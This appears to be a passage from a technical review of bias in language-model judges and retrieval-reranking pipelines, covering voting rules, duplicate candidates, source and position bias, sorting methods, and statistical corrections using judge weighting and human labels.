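Choosing a rule that handles cycles better may gain little. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four small or older models compare the coherence of summaries from eight systems. The judges produced cycles in only 1% to 4% of all possible triples, but between a third and a half of the source documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar then ranked the systems with five rules, including win rate, Bradley-Terry, Copeland and a close relative of Kemeny's rule. Switching rules changed the number of pairs that differed from the human ranking by at most one out of 28. Switching judges made a much larger difference. With win rates, GPT-4o-mini ordered four pairs differently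 from humans, while Mistral-Small-3.1 ordered 13 differently.

Gupta and Kumar interpret the cycles as scattered noise, and *Voting with the Graph* (2025) attributes them mainly to random errors. This makes cycles a poor test for bias. A noiseless judge that adds a fixed bonus for polish never produces a cycle, however large the bonus. Repairing cycles would remove some of a judge's noise but leave this bias in place.

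Some biases can cause cycles, though. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst, but C is the most polished and A the least. If neighboring answers are too close in quality for the judge to tell apart, and it decides by polish, B beats A and C beats B. But A is better than C by enough for the judge to notice, so A beats C, which completes the cycle. This would fit Xu, Ruis and colleagues' finding that GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions were most common among models of similar strength, although noise would produce the same pattern.

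### Who else is in the pool

A ranking by average wins also depends on which other candidates take part. In the five-judge example, C could be a slightly worse copy of B, since every judge ranks it directly below B. Without C, A beats B three to two and comes first under every rule. Adding C gives B five more wins and A three, so B moves into first place in the league with seven wins to A's six, even though no judge has changed their mind about A and B.

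Copeland's and Kemeny's rules still put A first, because A beats both of the others. Copies also don't change the order, given enough verdicts, if all the judges instead share one fixed bonus and each verdict follows the Bradley-Terry formula, because copies don't affect any candidate's apparent quality. The pool matters when judges disagree systematically or when their errors depend on the pair.

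In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) showed that adding near-copies of some answers can change which answers score highest. They had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three groups of readers, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They then trained a scoring model on the simulated readers' comparisons using the standard Bradley-Terry method. Descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but those about art did after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions. When they modified the fit to give less weight to descriptions that resembled others, adding the copies barely changed the scores. They designed the test to show the problem, so it doesn't measure how often near-copies distort rankings in practice.

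Submitting copies of a model can help a developer even if every voter has the same preferences. Each copy gets its own set of votes, so a developer who submits several has more chances of a lucky result. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. A developer who submits five copies raises its chance to 5 in 14, or about 36%. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, simulated leaderboards using Arena's published ratings as the true strengths, and found that some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. This advantage comes from noise, so it disappears with enough votes.

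Hays and colleagues propose asking developers to rank their own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its developer had ranked above it. A developer with two identical models would have to guess which one would score higher by chance, and this would remove nearly all of the advantage of entering copies. Copies also have less effect under some voting rules. According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), the Ranked Pairs rule keeps the same winner when copies enter an ordinary election, whereas Elo ratings can change.

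Repeated questions can distort a league in a similar way. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) ranked 17 models on 500 questions, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked first, but adding 250 copies of questions on which it did badly moved it well down the Elo ranking. A rule that resists copies of candidates wouldn't prevent this, because each question acts as a voter, and voting rules are supposed to count every voter. Liu and colleagues' own rating method, based on game theory, gives no extra weight to repeated questions and kept Gemini in first place.

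## What happens when a retrieval stage picks the candidates first?

In a search system, the judge compares only the documents that an earlier stage, the retriever, has selected, so bias can enter before the judge compares anything. The retriever scores every document in the collection, often by converting the query and the documents into lists of numbers and measuring how well they match. It passes on the top scorers, typically 50 to 1,000 documents according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026). The ranker, often a language-model judge, then puts them in order, and only the first few go to the user or to another model that writes an answer.

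The shortlist caps the quality of the result because the ranker can't restore documents that retrieval dropped. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) measured this cap using search queries with human relevance labels. It took the 100 passages that keyword matching retrieved for each query and put them in the best possible order. That order scored 0.892 on NDCG@10, which measures the first ten results, gives more credit for relevant ones near the top, and has a maximum of 1.

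The retriever also determines the mix of documents in the shortlist. A ranker with the same bias compounds the retriever's bias, while one with the opposite bias partly offsets it.

### A shortlist that is 40% human-written

Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of human-written and machine-written passages, all equally relevant. The retriever favors machine-written text, so each place in the shortlist has only a 40% chance of going to a human-written passage. The ranker also favors machine-written text, picking it in 60% of mixed pairs. By the knockout recursion, the human-written share falls from 40% to 35%, then 31%, then 26% over the three rounds of an 8-entry knockout. The table compares this with other shortlists.

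| Human-written share of shortlist | Human-written winner, unbiased ranker | Human-written winner, biased ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 60% | 45% |

The retriever's bias alone lowers the chance of a human-written winner by 10 percentage points, the ranker's alone lowers it by about 15, and the two together lower it by about 24. Neither stage amplifies the other's bias. The retriever's bias multiplies the odds of a human-written winner by 0.67 and the ranker's multiplies them by 0.54. The product is 0.36, which matches the full calculation.

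In the last row, the retriever favors human-written text and nearly offsets the ranker. That balance depends on the length of the tournament, because the retriever's bias acts once and the ranker's acts in every round. In a 64-entry knockout with the same 60% share, a human-written passage would win 31% of the time. Collecting more verdicts per match also amplifies the ranker's bias. If the majority of five independent verdicts decided each match, the 26% in the first row would fall to 17%.

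### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers built on language models rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed the bias to retrievers overrating text with low perplexity, which is text that a language model can easily predict. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity.

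Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result but questioned how widely it holds. The earlier work used only retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl tested some retrievers before that training and found no consistent preference. On a set of 300 scientific claims, the retriever Contriever, before training on MS MARCO, put the relevant human-written passage first for 27.7% of claims and its machine-written counterpart first for 22.7%. After the training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. They also measured perplexity using the retrievers' internal representations, and it agreed with relevance about as often as chance.

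Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, confirmed the role of training by testing 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels leaned toward machine-written text on every collection, although not always significantly. General-purpose retrievers and those trained without labels leaned in both directions. Three of the retrievers trained without labels were then trained on MS MARCO, and all three shifted toward machine-written text.

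One proposed explanation is that retrievers learn a shortcut from the relevance labels. Passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same ways. This gives some support to the idea that retrievers prefer machine-written passages because of their lower perplexity, but the direct link is weak. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and retrieval score was between −0.02 and −0.03. Fluency, as measured by perplexity, therefore can't explain much of the preference, though other stylistic features might.

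The example's shortlist, which is 40% human-written, is more biased than is typical for these five retrievers. Huang and colleagues subtract the machine-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving more weight to higher positions. Their scores average about −0.10, or a human-written share of 45%. The share was 40% or lower in 10 of the 70 combinations of retriever and collection. If the shortlist were 45% human-written, a human-written passage would win the 8-entry knockout about 31% of the time. The retrievers are several years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

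### Does the ranker share the preference?

The evidence that rankers favor machine-written text is weaker. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate the relevance of both versions. If anything, the rewritten passages got slightly more low ratings. Another ranker, RankT5, gave most passages nearly the same score before and after rewriting, and the few scores that changed rose about as often as they fell.

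Gemini rated each passage alone on a four-point scale, which could have hidden a small preference that would show up in direct comparisons. RankT5's scores are much finer, so rounding can't explain its result. RankT5 was also trained on relevance labels, which suggests that such training doesn't always create the preference. But these are only two models, and one program did all the rewriting. The ranker's 60% preference in the example is therefore an assumption, and the 35% and 26% figures depend on it.

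Balog and colleagues did find a strong bias of another kind, toward the rankings that language models produce. They compared seven language-model rankers with the best possible order according to human relevance labels. On the 2019 queries, that order scored 0.892 by the human labels, and the top language-model ranker scored 0.747. With labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the scores were 0.864 and 0.947. All seven rankers beat the human-based order by Gemini's labels, on both the 2019 and the 2020 queries.

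When a ranker and a judge make the same mistake in estimating relevance, the judge counts it as correct. Some of the reversal may come from errors in the human labels, which the best possible order follows exactly. But the result is still a serious problem for anyone who uses one language model to check another's ranking.

Using a ranker and a judge from the same model family may make this worse. On the 2020 queries, the ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash came first by Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, while human labels put two rankers based on older Google models slightly ahead of it. The difference between the Gemini ranker and the top ranker by human labels was significant under Gemini's labels but not under the human ones. This fits the self-preference found among judges on panels, but one ranker from the judge's family is not enough to establish it.

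### Does a longer shortlist help?

A longer shortlist gives the ranker a chance to find relevant documents that the retriever ranked low, but it also gives the ranker more irrelevant documents to overrate. Zamani, Bendersky and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Retrieval-Conditioned Reranking*, derive the chance that an imperfect ranker puts a relevant document first:

$$P = \frac{1-\epsilon_+}{(1-\epsilon_+) + (\rho-1)\,\epsilon_-}$$

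Here ε₊ and ε₋ are the ranker's average error rates on relevant and irrelevant documents, and ρ is the number of shortlisted documents per relevant one. The model gives each document a weight, averaging 1 − ε₊ for relevant documents and ε₋ for irrelevant ones, and a document's chance of coming first is proportional to its weight. If both error rates are 10% and one document in five is relevant, P is 0.9/(0.9 + 4 × 0.1), or 69%. If a longer shortlist adds only irrelevant documents, so that one in ten is relevant, P falls to 50%.

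*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested much longer shortlists than usual. It combined three retrievers with five rankers that score documents one at a time, on eight collections, some from companies. Reranking fewer than 100 documents usually improved recall, the share of relevant documents that reached the top ten. Beyond that, recall often fell, and with thousands of documents many rankers did worse than a good retriever alone. But on the company collections, reranking keyword search results kept helping as the shortlist grew, probably because keyword search was much weaker there.

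The ranker made some bizarre mistakes. For a query about how proteins change in human cells, the retriever ranked a relevant document second and a paper on an unrelated part of cell division below 3,300th. The ranker put the relevant document 40th and the unrelated one sixth. Even rare mistakes like this can matter when the shortlist is long. If one irrelevant document in 500 scores high enough to outrank a relevant one, a shortlist of 100 contains 0.2 such documents on average, while a shortlist of 5,000 contains ten, enough to fill the first page of results.

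The retriever had been filtering out documents that the ranker misjudged. Two stages with different errors can correct each other this way, but not when they share a bias. For example, a retriever that also favors machine-written text will let through the passages that the ranker overrates.

Jacob and colleagues first wrote that recall fell "precipitously", but described the decline as gradual in a July 2025 revision. They also found that GPT-4o-mini declined less than the other rankers when it ordered groups of documents together. More recent results are mixed. In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), lengthening the shortlist from 10 to 100 documents raised NDCG@10 from about 33 to 40 on a scale of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the ranker. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) lengthened the shortlist from 50 to 100 and found no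 clear change, since this added only eight query-document pairs known to be relevant.

*Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) reports a larger drop on a product-ranking task. The decision model Jev's score fell from 0.293 to 0.077 as the number of candidates rose from 20 to 200. Finding one relevant item among more candidates is harder for any ranker, so this drop is weaker evidence against long shortlists than it seems.

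None of these tests tracked how much of the shortlist was machine-written. In principle, a longer shortlist should reduce the effect of the retriever's bias, since a shortlist of the whole collection would have the same even mix as the collection. The ranker's bias would then decide the result, and in a knockout it would act over more rounds.

### The retriever's order gets through too

The retriever can bias the ranker even when the shortlist contains every document it should. Language models often rank documents listwise, reading many at once and writing out an order. Systems usually present the documents in the retriever's order, so a ranker with a position bias toward the top of the list favors the documents the retriever ranked highest.

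Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* that passages late in the input were less likely to reach the top of the ranking. When they shuffled the passages, the average NDCG@10 of a ranker called First fell from 51.6 to 49.8 over ten collections. The score of a ranker they trained without varying the passage order fell much further, from 50.2 to 40.3. They suggest the training data is partly responsible, because its relevant passages tend to come early in the list.

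The paper's own ranker, which corrects for position during training, fell only from 52.4 to 52.0. It did slightly worse than one other ranker when the relevant passage was among the first three in the input. Some position bias can therefore help if the retriever's order is good, because that order contains information about relevance, though it also contains the retriever's biases.

Listwise ranking gives another advantage to the documents the retriever ranked highest. Because a long list is hard to rank at once, systems often use a sliding window. The model orders the bottom 20 documents, then moves up ten places and orders 20 again, including the ten it just ranked highest. *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) calculates that with 50 documents, each appears in 1.6 windows on average, but the number of windows a document must get through depends on where it starts. In a list of 100, a document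 that starts at the bottom must finish in the top half of nine windows in a row to reach the top ten, while one that starts in the top ten must do so only once. If a relevant document has an independent 95% chance of doing so in each window, it reaches the top ten 63% of the time from the bottom and 95% of the time from the top. The procedure therefore passes on some of the retriever's bias, even though the ranker in this example has none.

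The same thing happens when a model's output is unusable. In the GPT-4o-mini test, Jacob and colleagues kept the retriever's order for any window where the model repeated a document or refused to rank. This happened in about 5% of calls with 100 documents.

### How far one wrong verdict can spread

Pairwise rankers avoid long inputs, but they need a sorting method to choose which pairs to compare. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023), an early and influential version, tested three methods. The first compares all pairs and ranks documents by their wins. The second, heapsort, arranges the documents in a tree in which each should beat the two below it, then repeatedly removes the top one and repairs the tree. The third, a pairwise sliding window, works up from the bottom of the retriever's list, comparing neighbors and swapping them if the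 lower one is better. Each pass should put one more document in its correct place at the top.

The table adds the knockout and shows the largest effect one wrong verdict can have if all the others are right. The heapsort counts are approximate.

| Method | Comparisons for 100 documents | Worst effect of one wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | Two documents move by a place or two |
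| Heapsort | About 1,000 | The worst document comes first, or the best ends near the bottom |
| Sliding window, ten passes | 945 | The best document stays far down the list |
| Knockout | 99 | The best document goes out in its first match |

Comparing all pairs is the safest method because each document has 98 other results to offset a mistake. In heapsort, a bad document that wrongly wins the comparison for the top of the tree comes out first, and no later comparison checks it. If it wrongly beats the best document lower down, the best document can stay beneath it.

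The sliding window limits how far a bad document can rise, since one undeserved win moves it up only one place before it loses to the next document. A wrong loss to a neighbor does more harm to a good document. The next pass can correct the mistake, but only if the judge changes its verdict. If the judge repeats the mistake, the document stays stuck on every pass and blocks the documents below that can't beat it, so the order stays close to the retriever's. The 2023 paper acknowledges that this method could depend heavily on the starting order, although its experiments with ten passes showed little sensitivity to it.

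*Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) recommends another method, Quicksort, because the number of calls is what matters with language models, and one call can handle several comparisons. Quicksort compares every document with one chosen document and splits the list into better and worse. A document placed on the wrong side stays there, so one error can move it far from its correct rank. The paper leaves open how much inconsistent verdicts harm the ranking.

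Repeating a tournament can also limit the damage, because a good document that is unlucky in one tournament can still earn points in the others. *TourRank* (2024) has a model select the best documents from small groups, cutting 100 documents to 50, 20, 10, 5 and then 2. Documents earn points for how far they get, and the final ranking adds up the points from several tournaments. With GPT-4o-mini, using five tournaments instead of one raised NDCG@10 from 73.4 to 75.6 on one collection and from 67.9 to 70.1 on another.

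These safeguards work against isolated errors. When a preference recurs, such as one for machine-written text, the choice of sorting method matters less than whether the retriever and the ranker share that preference.

### Following a bias from end to end

No study appears to have measured how a preference for machine-written text passes through retrieval, ranking and the final choice. Balog and colleagues tested a ranker and a judge together, but they chose a balanced sample of passages to keep the retriever's bias out.

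The closest evidence concerns systems in which a language model writes an answer from retrieved documents. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), the bias of the answers rose linearly with the bias of the retriever for every language model tested. The retriever that made the answers neutral was usually biased in the opposite direction to the language model. A retriever with 109 million parameters could offset the bias of a language model with 405 billion, if the larger model was sensitive enough to the retrieved documents. This supports the idea that opposite biases offset each other, but the amount of opposite bias needed differed between models, so replacing the model could make the answers biased again. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends this approach to several retrieved documents and allows a document's effect to depend on its position.

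In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) followed gender bias through a system with a retriever, a ranker and a language model. Each question had two correct answers, one man and one woman, and the right reply was "both". They measured how much more often the system named only the man than only the woman. On eight of nine topics, the woman's article reached the top five more often than the man's, yet the final answers favored the man on four topics. The documents alone would have predicted the bias in the answers poorly.

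The typical topic had a bias of 1.75 percentage points in one direction or the other, so the average over topics, only −0.04 points, was also misleading. Park and colleagues then trained a separate version of the ranker for each topic, using the language model's answers to decide which way to correct it. This cut the average size of the bias by 51% without making the answers less accurate. A single ranker for all topics did less well because it applied the correction that most topics needed and pushed the others the wrong way.

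## Can the bias be estimated and subtracted?

An evaluator can use ordinary comparisons to estimate and subtract position bias, but not a shared preference for length that remains after swapping, voting and tournament design. To correct for position, the evaluator fits the Bradley-Terry model with an advantage k for the first slot, then ranks the candidates by quality, q, alone. The model can also include a bonus c for a feature x such as length, but ordinary comparisons contain no information about c.

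### Why position is measurable and length isn't

Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove this in one line. Choose any number δ, add δx to each candidate's quality, and subtract δ from c. The log odds of every match stay the same:

$$(q_A + \delta x_A) - (q_B + \delta x_B) + (c - \delta)(x_A - x_B) + k = q_A - q_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + k$$

In the earlier example, the elaborate answer had a quality of 0.4 and a bonus of 1.0. The judge would give the same verdicts if its quality were 1.4 with no bonus, or 2.4 with a penalty of 1.0.

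Position is different, as a loop of three matches shows. Suppose A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. The log odds that the candidate in the first slot wins add up to

$$(q_A - q_B + k) + (q_B - q_C + k) + (q_C - q_A + k) = 3k$$

Quality cancels and leaves only the position effect. A bonus for length would cancel too, because the three differences in x also add up to zero. A candidate's length and quality stay the same from match to match, but its position can change. Cai and colleagues give a general condition: k can be measured if the comparisons link all the candidates and at least three candidates have all met one another, regardless of which came first in each match.

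More data doesn't help estimate the length bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues took 48 pools of overviews, changed c and refitted the qualities. The fit to the verdicts was the same to four decimal places each time, whether a pool had 240 comparisons or 6,320.

A fitting program will still report a value for c. Such programs often include a prior, a mild preference for small values of q and c, and the prior picks one of the many splits that fit equally well. If x is 1 for elaborate answers and 0 for terse ones, and the prior on c is weak, the reported value is approximately

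$$\hat{c} \approx \text{mean apparent quality (elaborate)} - \text{mean apparent quality (terse)}$$

The fit assumes that elaborate and terse answers are equally good on average, so it treats the whole gap between them as bias. If elaborate answers lead by 1.0 units and 0.4 of that lead reflects better quality, the correction leaves every elaborate answer 0.4 units too low.

The proof applies when each candidate is a single text. A leaderboard ranks models, and a model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. The fit can therefore estimate c by comparing how often a model wins when its answers are longer and when they are shorter. This also assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. If the longer answers contain more useful content, the fit will count some of their added quality as bias.

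### Where the correction helps and where it hurts

Xu, Zeng and colleagues applied the correction to their overviews of the Moon. The table shows the average number of the five best overviews that the rankings found using all the comparisons.

| Judge | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 87% |
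| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 12% | 8% |
| Seven stronger judges | 100% | 100% |

The first five judges gained 20 to 32 percentage points. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant, because the other three judged too few pools. The average for all five rose from about 61% to about 85%, whereas swapping the order had not improved it. A simpler method, which subtracts the part of a candidate's fitted strength that its length predicts, did equally well.

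The correction also made it worthwhile to concentrate comparisons on candidates near the cut-off. With Llama as the judge and 120 comparisons, doing so raised the corrected ranking's score by 21 points, from 61% to 82%, compared with one point for the uncorrected ranking.

The correction suits these pools unusually well because Xu, Zeng and colleagues assigned the elaborate style independently of quality, as the fit assumes. Style was also independent of quality in a second set of overviews, about Python and algorithms, and the gain there was similar. Even under these conditions, the correction lowered the share found from 86% to 79% when the simulated judge was unbiased.

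On SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tend to be better, and the correction reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose. The correction became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the size of the bias and the number of candidates. An evaluator can't tell whether the correction will help or harm without quality labels, and having labels for every candidate would make the judge unnecessary.

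### The same answer in two styles

One way to estimate the bias is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. The versions have the same quality but different values of x, so the proof no longer applies. When the judge compares them directly, quality cancels, and the log odds that the elaborate version wins are c + k when it comes first and c − k when it comes second. If the judge picks it 85% of the time in the first slot and 70% in the second, the log odds are 1.73 and 0.85, so c is 1.29 and k is 0.44.

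Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this with four open models as judges and 24 pools, each with 15 overviews in both styles. The verdicts determined c in every pool. In another test with only eight overviews, the best value of c in a range two units wide made the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst value. Forty overviews gave far stronger evidence. A strong prior on quality still pulled the estimate toward zero, but more data can fix this.

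Doubling the number of texts from 15 to 30 roughly quadruples the comparisons in a round-robin, from 105 to 435. If the bonus is the same for every text, the evaluator can avoid most of the extra comparisons by measuring it on a sample and subtracting it everywhere. That assumption is doubtful, since the bonus may vary with the subject. She also has to produce the second version without changing the content. Xu, Zeng and colleagues could add or omit empty clauses, but rewriting a legal argument or a research summary at half the length would probably lose some of the content.

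A judge's preference between two versions of the same content may not be all bias either, because good formatting can make an answer easier to read. Soumik had two people compare 30 pairs of answers in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings and bullet points. The two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of five judge models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. Most of the four judges' preference therefore looks like bias. Thirty pairs are too few to establish that the human preference is real, but if it is, subtracting the judges' whole preference would leave formatted answers slightly underrated.

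### A few trusted labels

The other option is to check the correction against external labels. In Xu, Zeng and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator collects a small number of trusted pairwise verdicts, from people or a strong judge, and uses the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does.

They simulated this procedure 100 times on each of 60 pools. With ten or more trusted labels, it never turned on the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. The true rate of this error could be as high as 6%, because the 6,000 trials reused the same 60 pools. In pools where the correction would have helped, the procedure turned it on only 22% of the time with five labels and 59% of the time with 40. With 40 labels, rankings in those pools found 76% of the top candidates, compared with 85% if the correction had always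 been on.

Forty labels from a strong judge cost about 14 cents at July 2026 prices, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one pool. Ranking the pool with GPT-5.1 instead cost about 28 cents and found 93% of the top five, compared with 89% for GPT-4o-mini with the correction and well-chosen comparisons. The labels become a minor expense if the evaluator reuses the decision for many pools, but reusing it is safe only while the relation between length and quality stays the same.

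Labels from a strong model can also make a good correction look harmful, if that model shares the cheap judge's bias toward length. This may have happened in Xu, Zeng and colleagues' test on Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4. The correction seemed to do harm there, lowering the share of the top two answers found from 58% to 52%, but they note that GPT-4 itself rewards detail. Human labels avoid this problem to the extent that people don't share the bias, but they cost much more.

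With more labels, an evaluator can estimate the correction instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues did this on LLMBar. In one group of its misleading pairs, the longer answer was correct only 13% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini chose it 40% of the time. They fitted a correction for length and format to some of the human labels and tested it on the rest. The correction raised the judge's accuracy on this group from 58% to 86% but made almost no difference on ordinary pairs.

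### Giving reliable judges more weight

Several 2026 methods use a panel's own verdicts to work out which judges deserve more weight, without any labels. The usual model gives each judge j a sharpness g:

$$P(j \text{ picks } A \text{ over } B) = s\big(g_j\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

All judges share the same strengths r. A judge with a g near zero is close to guessing, and one with a large g separates candidates decisively. Doubling every g and halving every r leaves the predicted odds unchanged, but the ratios between judges' g values can be measured. If one judge's log odds are twice another's on every pair, its g is twice as large. The fit gives judges with a larger g more influence over r.

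*Who can we trust?* tested its version, BT-sigma, with eight small open models. On SummEval, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.494 with equal weights to 0.505 with BT-sigma. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, scored 0.504 with its own Bradley-Terry fit, so the weighted panel matched its best member without anyone having to identify that member. On a set of dialogue replies, the gain over equal weights was also about 0.01.

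*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to ordinary win-or-lose verdicts. Ten models judged 20 early chatbots from Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation with the ranking from human votes was 0.970 when the judges had equal weights and 0.996 when their weights were estimated. The remaining disagreement is equivalent to swapping three pairs of neighbors in the ranking.

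The weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where Xu, Tan and colleagues say it belonged. But GPT-4's fitted strength was 0.728 and the runner-up's was 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21, so the two were effectively tied. They also report that the weighting narrowed the average confidence interval by 5%. But it shrank the range of strengths by about a third, so the intervals became wider relative to the gaps between chatbots.

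If judges differ only in sharpness, equal weighting still gives the right order once there are enough evenly distributed comparisons, because every judge favors the better candidate in every pair. Weighting mainly reduces the number of comparisons needed, though it may also improve the confidence intervals. In Xu, Tan and colleagues' simulations, intervals from the equal-weight model missed the true strengths more often as data accumulated, while those from the weighted model stayed close to 95% coverage. But all the simulated judges agreed on the true order, so the simulations don't test what happens when some judges are biased.

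A consistently biased judge can look very reliable under this model. Suppose two judges are unbiased, while a third gives elaborate answers a bonus of 1.0 and then triples every gap. True quality has a standard deviation of 1.0, and half of the answers are elaborate, regardless of quality. In a linear approximation that ignores the curve of s, a fit with equal weights gives elaborate answers a bonus of 0.6. Estimating each judge's sharpness raises that bonus to about 0.85, because the biased judge is also the most decisive and gets a sharpness estimate about 3.6 times that of the others.

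Real judges' sharpness does carry some information about accuracy. In *Who can we trust?*, judges' estimated sharpness on SummEval correlated at 0.72 with their agreement with people and at 0.90 with their freedom from cycles, so the estimate seems to measure consistency more closely than accuracy. A judge that always adds the same bonus for length is perfectly consistent in this sense. The paper acknowledges that if most of a panel is consistent and shares a bias, no method without outside labels can distinguish that majority from an accurate one.

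*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two general-purpose judges outvote a coding expert. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. The expert picks A over B 62% of the time, while the general-purpose judges do so only 15% of the time. When the three judges' verdicts are pooled, A wins only 31% of its comparisons with B. All three are equally sensitive to the panel's consensus, so weighting them by sensitivity can't give the expert more influence.

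Their own model adds terms for systematic disagreement. From these, the evaluator can see that the consensus puts B first and that one judge consistently puts A first. She then knows where to look, but she still has to find out which side is right.

### What human labels can buy

Cai and colleagues' DIAL combines many model verdicts with a few human ones. It first removes each judge's position effect, then extracts the ranking the judges share, and then uses human comparisons to adjust that ranking. DIAL's simplest form uses the human comparisons to set a single number, which stretches or shrinks the gaps between candidates.

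The saving comes from having less to estimate from human comparisons. With N candidates and n human comparisons, a ranking from human votes alone has an expected excess prediction error of about (N − 1)/(2n). Given plentiful model verdicts, the simplest form of DIAL has an error of about 1/(2n) plus a misfit, the error that remains because people and models disagree. For 20 chatbots and 800 human comparisons, the error is about 0.0119 with human votes alone and 0.0006 plus the misfit with DIAL. DIAL is therefore better if the misfit is below about 0.011. With 3,200 human comparisons, this limit falls to about 0.003, because the additional votes make the human-only ranking more accurate but don't reduce the misfit.

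A single number can't change the order of the candidates, except to reverse it. If all the judges overrate long answers, this form of DIAL overrates them too, however many human labels it uses. A broader form can also move the ranking in directions on which the judges disagree, which helps with a bias that only some of them have. The adaptive form also lets the human comparisons change the common ranking itself.

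Cai and colleagues tested the method with 21 judges and more than 410,000 verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, it took about 800 human comparisons to reliably get a usable Bradley-Terry fit from human votes alone, while DIAL agreed well with held-out human votes using fewer human comparisons. When they limited the model verdicts to 2,000, adding human labels improved the adaptive form but barely helped the fixed form.

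Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, used human labels to correct leniency. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high school students, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a share v of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge accepts a fraction t of valid items and rejects a fraction u of invalid ones, the share it accepts is

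$$a = v\,t + (1-v)(1-u)$$

With v = 0.93, t = 0.96 and u = 0.25, the judge accepts 94.5%. An evaluator who knows t and u can solve for v, but this means dividing by t + u − 1, which is only 0.21. An error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate therefore becomes an error of nearly five points in v.

Jain and colleagues estimated these rates for all the judges together, using human labels for some of the models that wrote the feedback. They then predicted the share of valid feedback for held-out labeled models. With no labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points. Labels for one model reduced it to about that of their best voting rule, which rejected an item if at least four of the 14 judges did. With labels for five models, it fell to 1.2 points.

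That last figure comes from an easy test. Only six models had labels, so each trial used five and predicted the sixth, and five of the six had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Guessing the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression halved that error, but it took roughly 200 hours of human work to label the five models that Jain and colleagues labeled themselves. The regression also assumes that each judge's t and u are the same for every model. Self-preference would violate this assumption, as would a writing style that makes one model's mistakes harder to spot.

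The formula also shows that ranking candidates takes less information than finding their absolute scores. If t + u is more than 1 and the same for every candidate, a higher acceptance rate always means a higher v, even if nobody knows t or u. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that this advantage generally disappears with three or more score levels. Suppose one candidate's scores are 15% ones, 65% twos and 20% threes, and another's are 40%, 20% and 40%. The first has the higher average, 2.05 to 2.00. But if the judge gives a two to 30% of the answers that deserve a three, and is otherwise accurate, the true averages are 2.14 and 2.17, so the second candidate is better. The scores alone can't show whether the judge makes this error.

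*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This condition is most likely to hold for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

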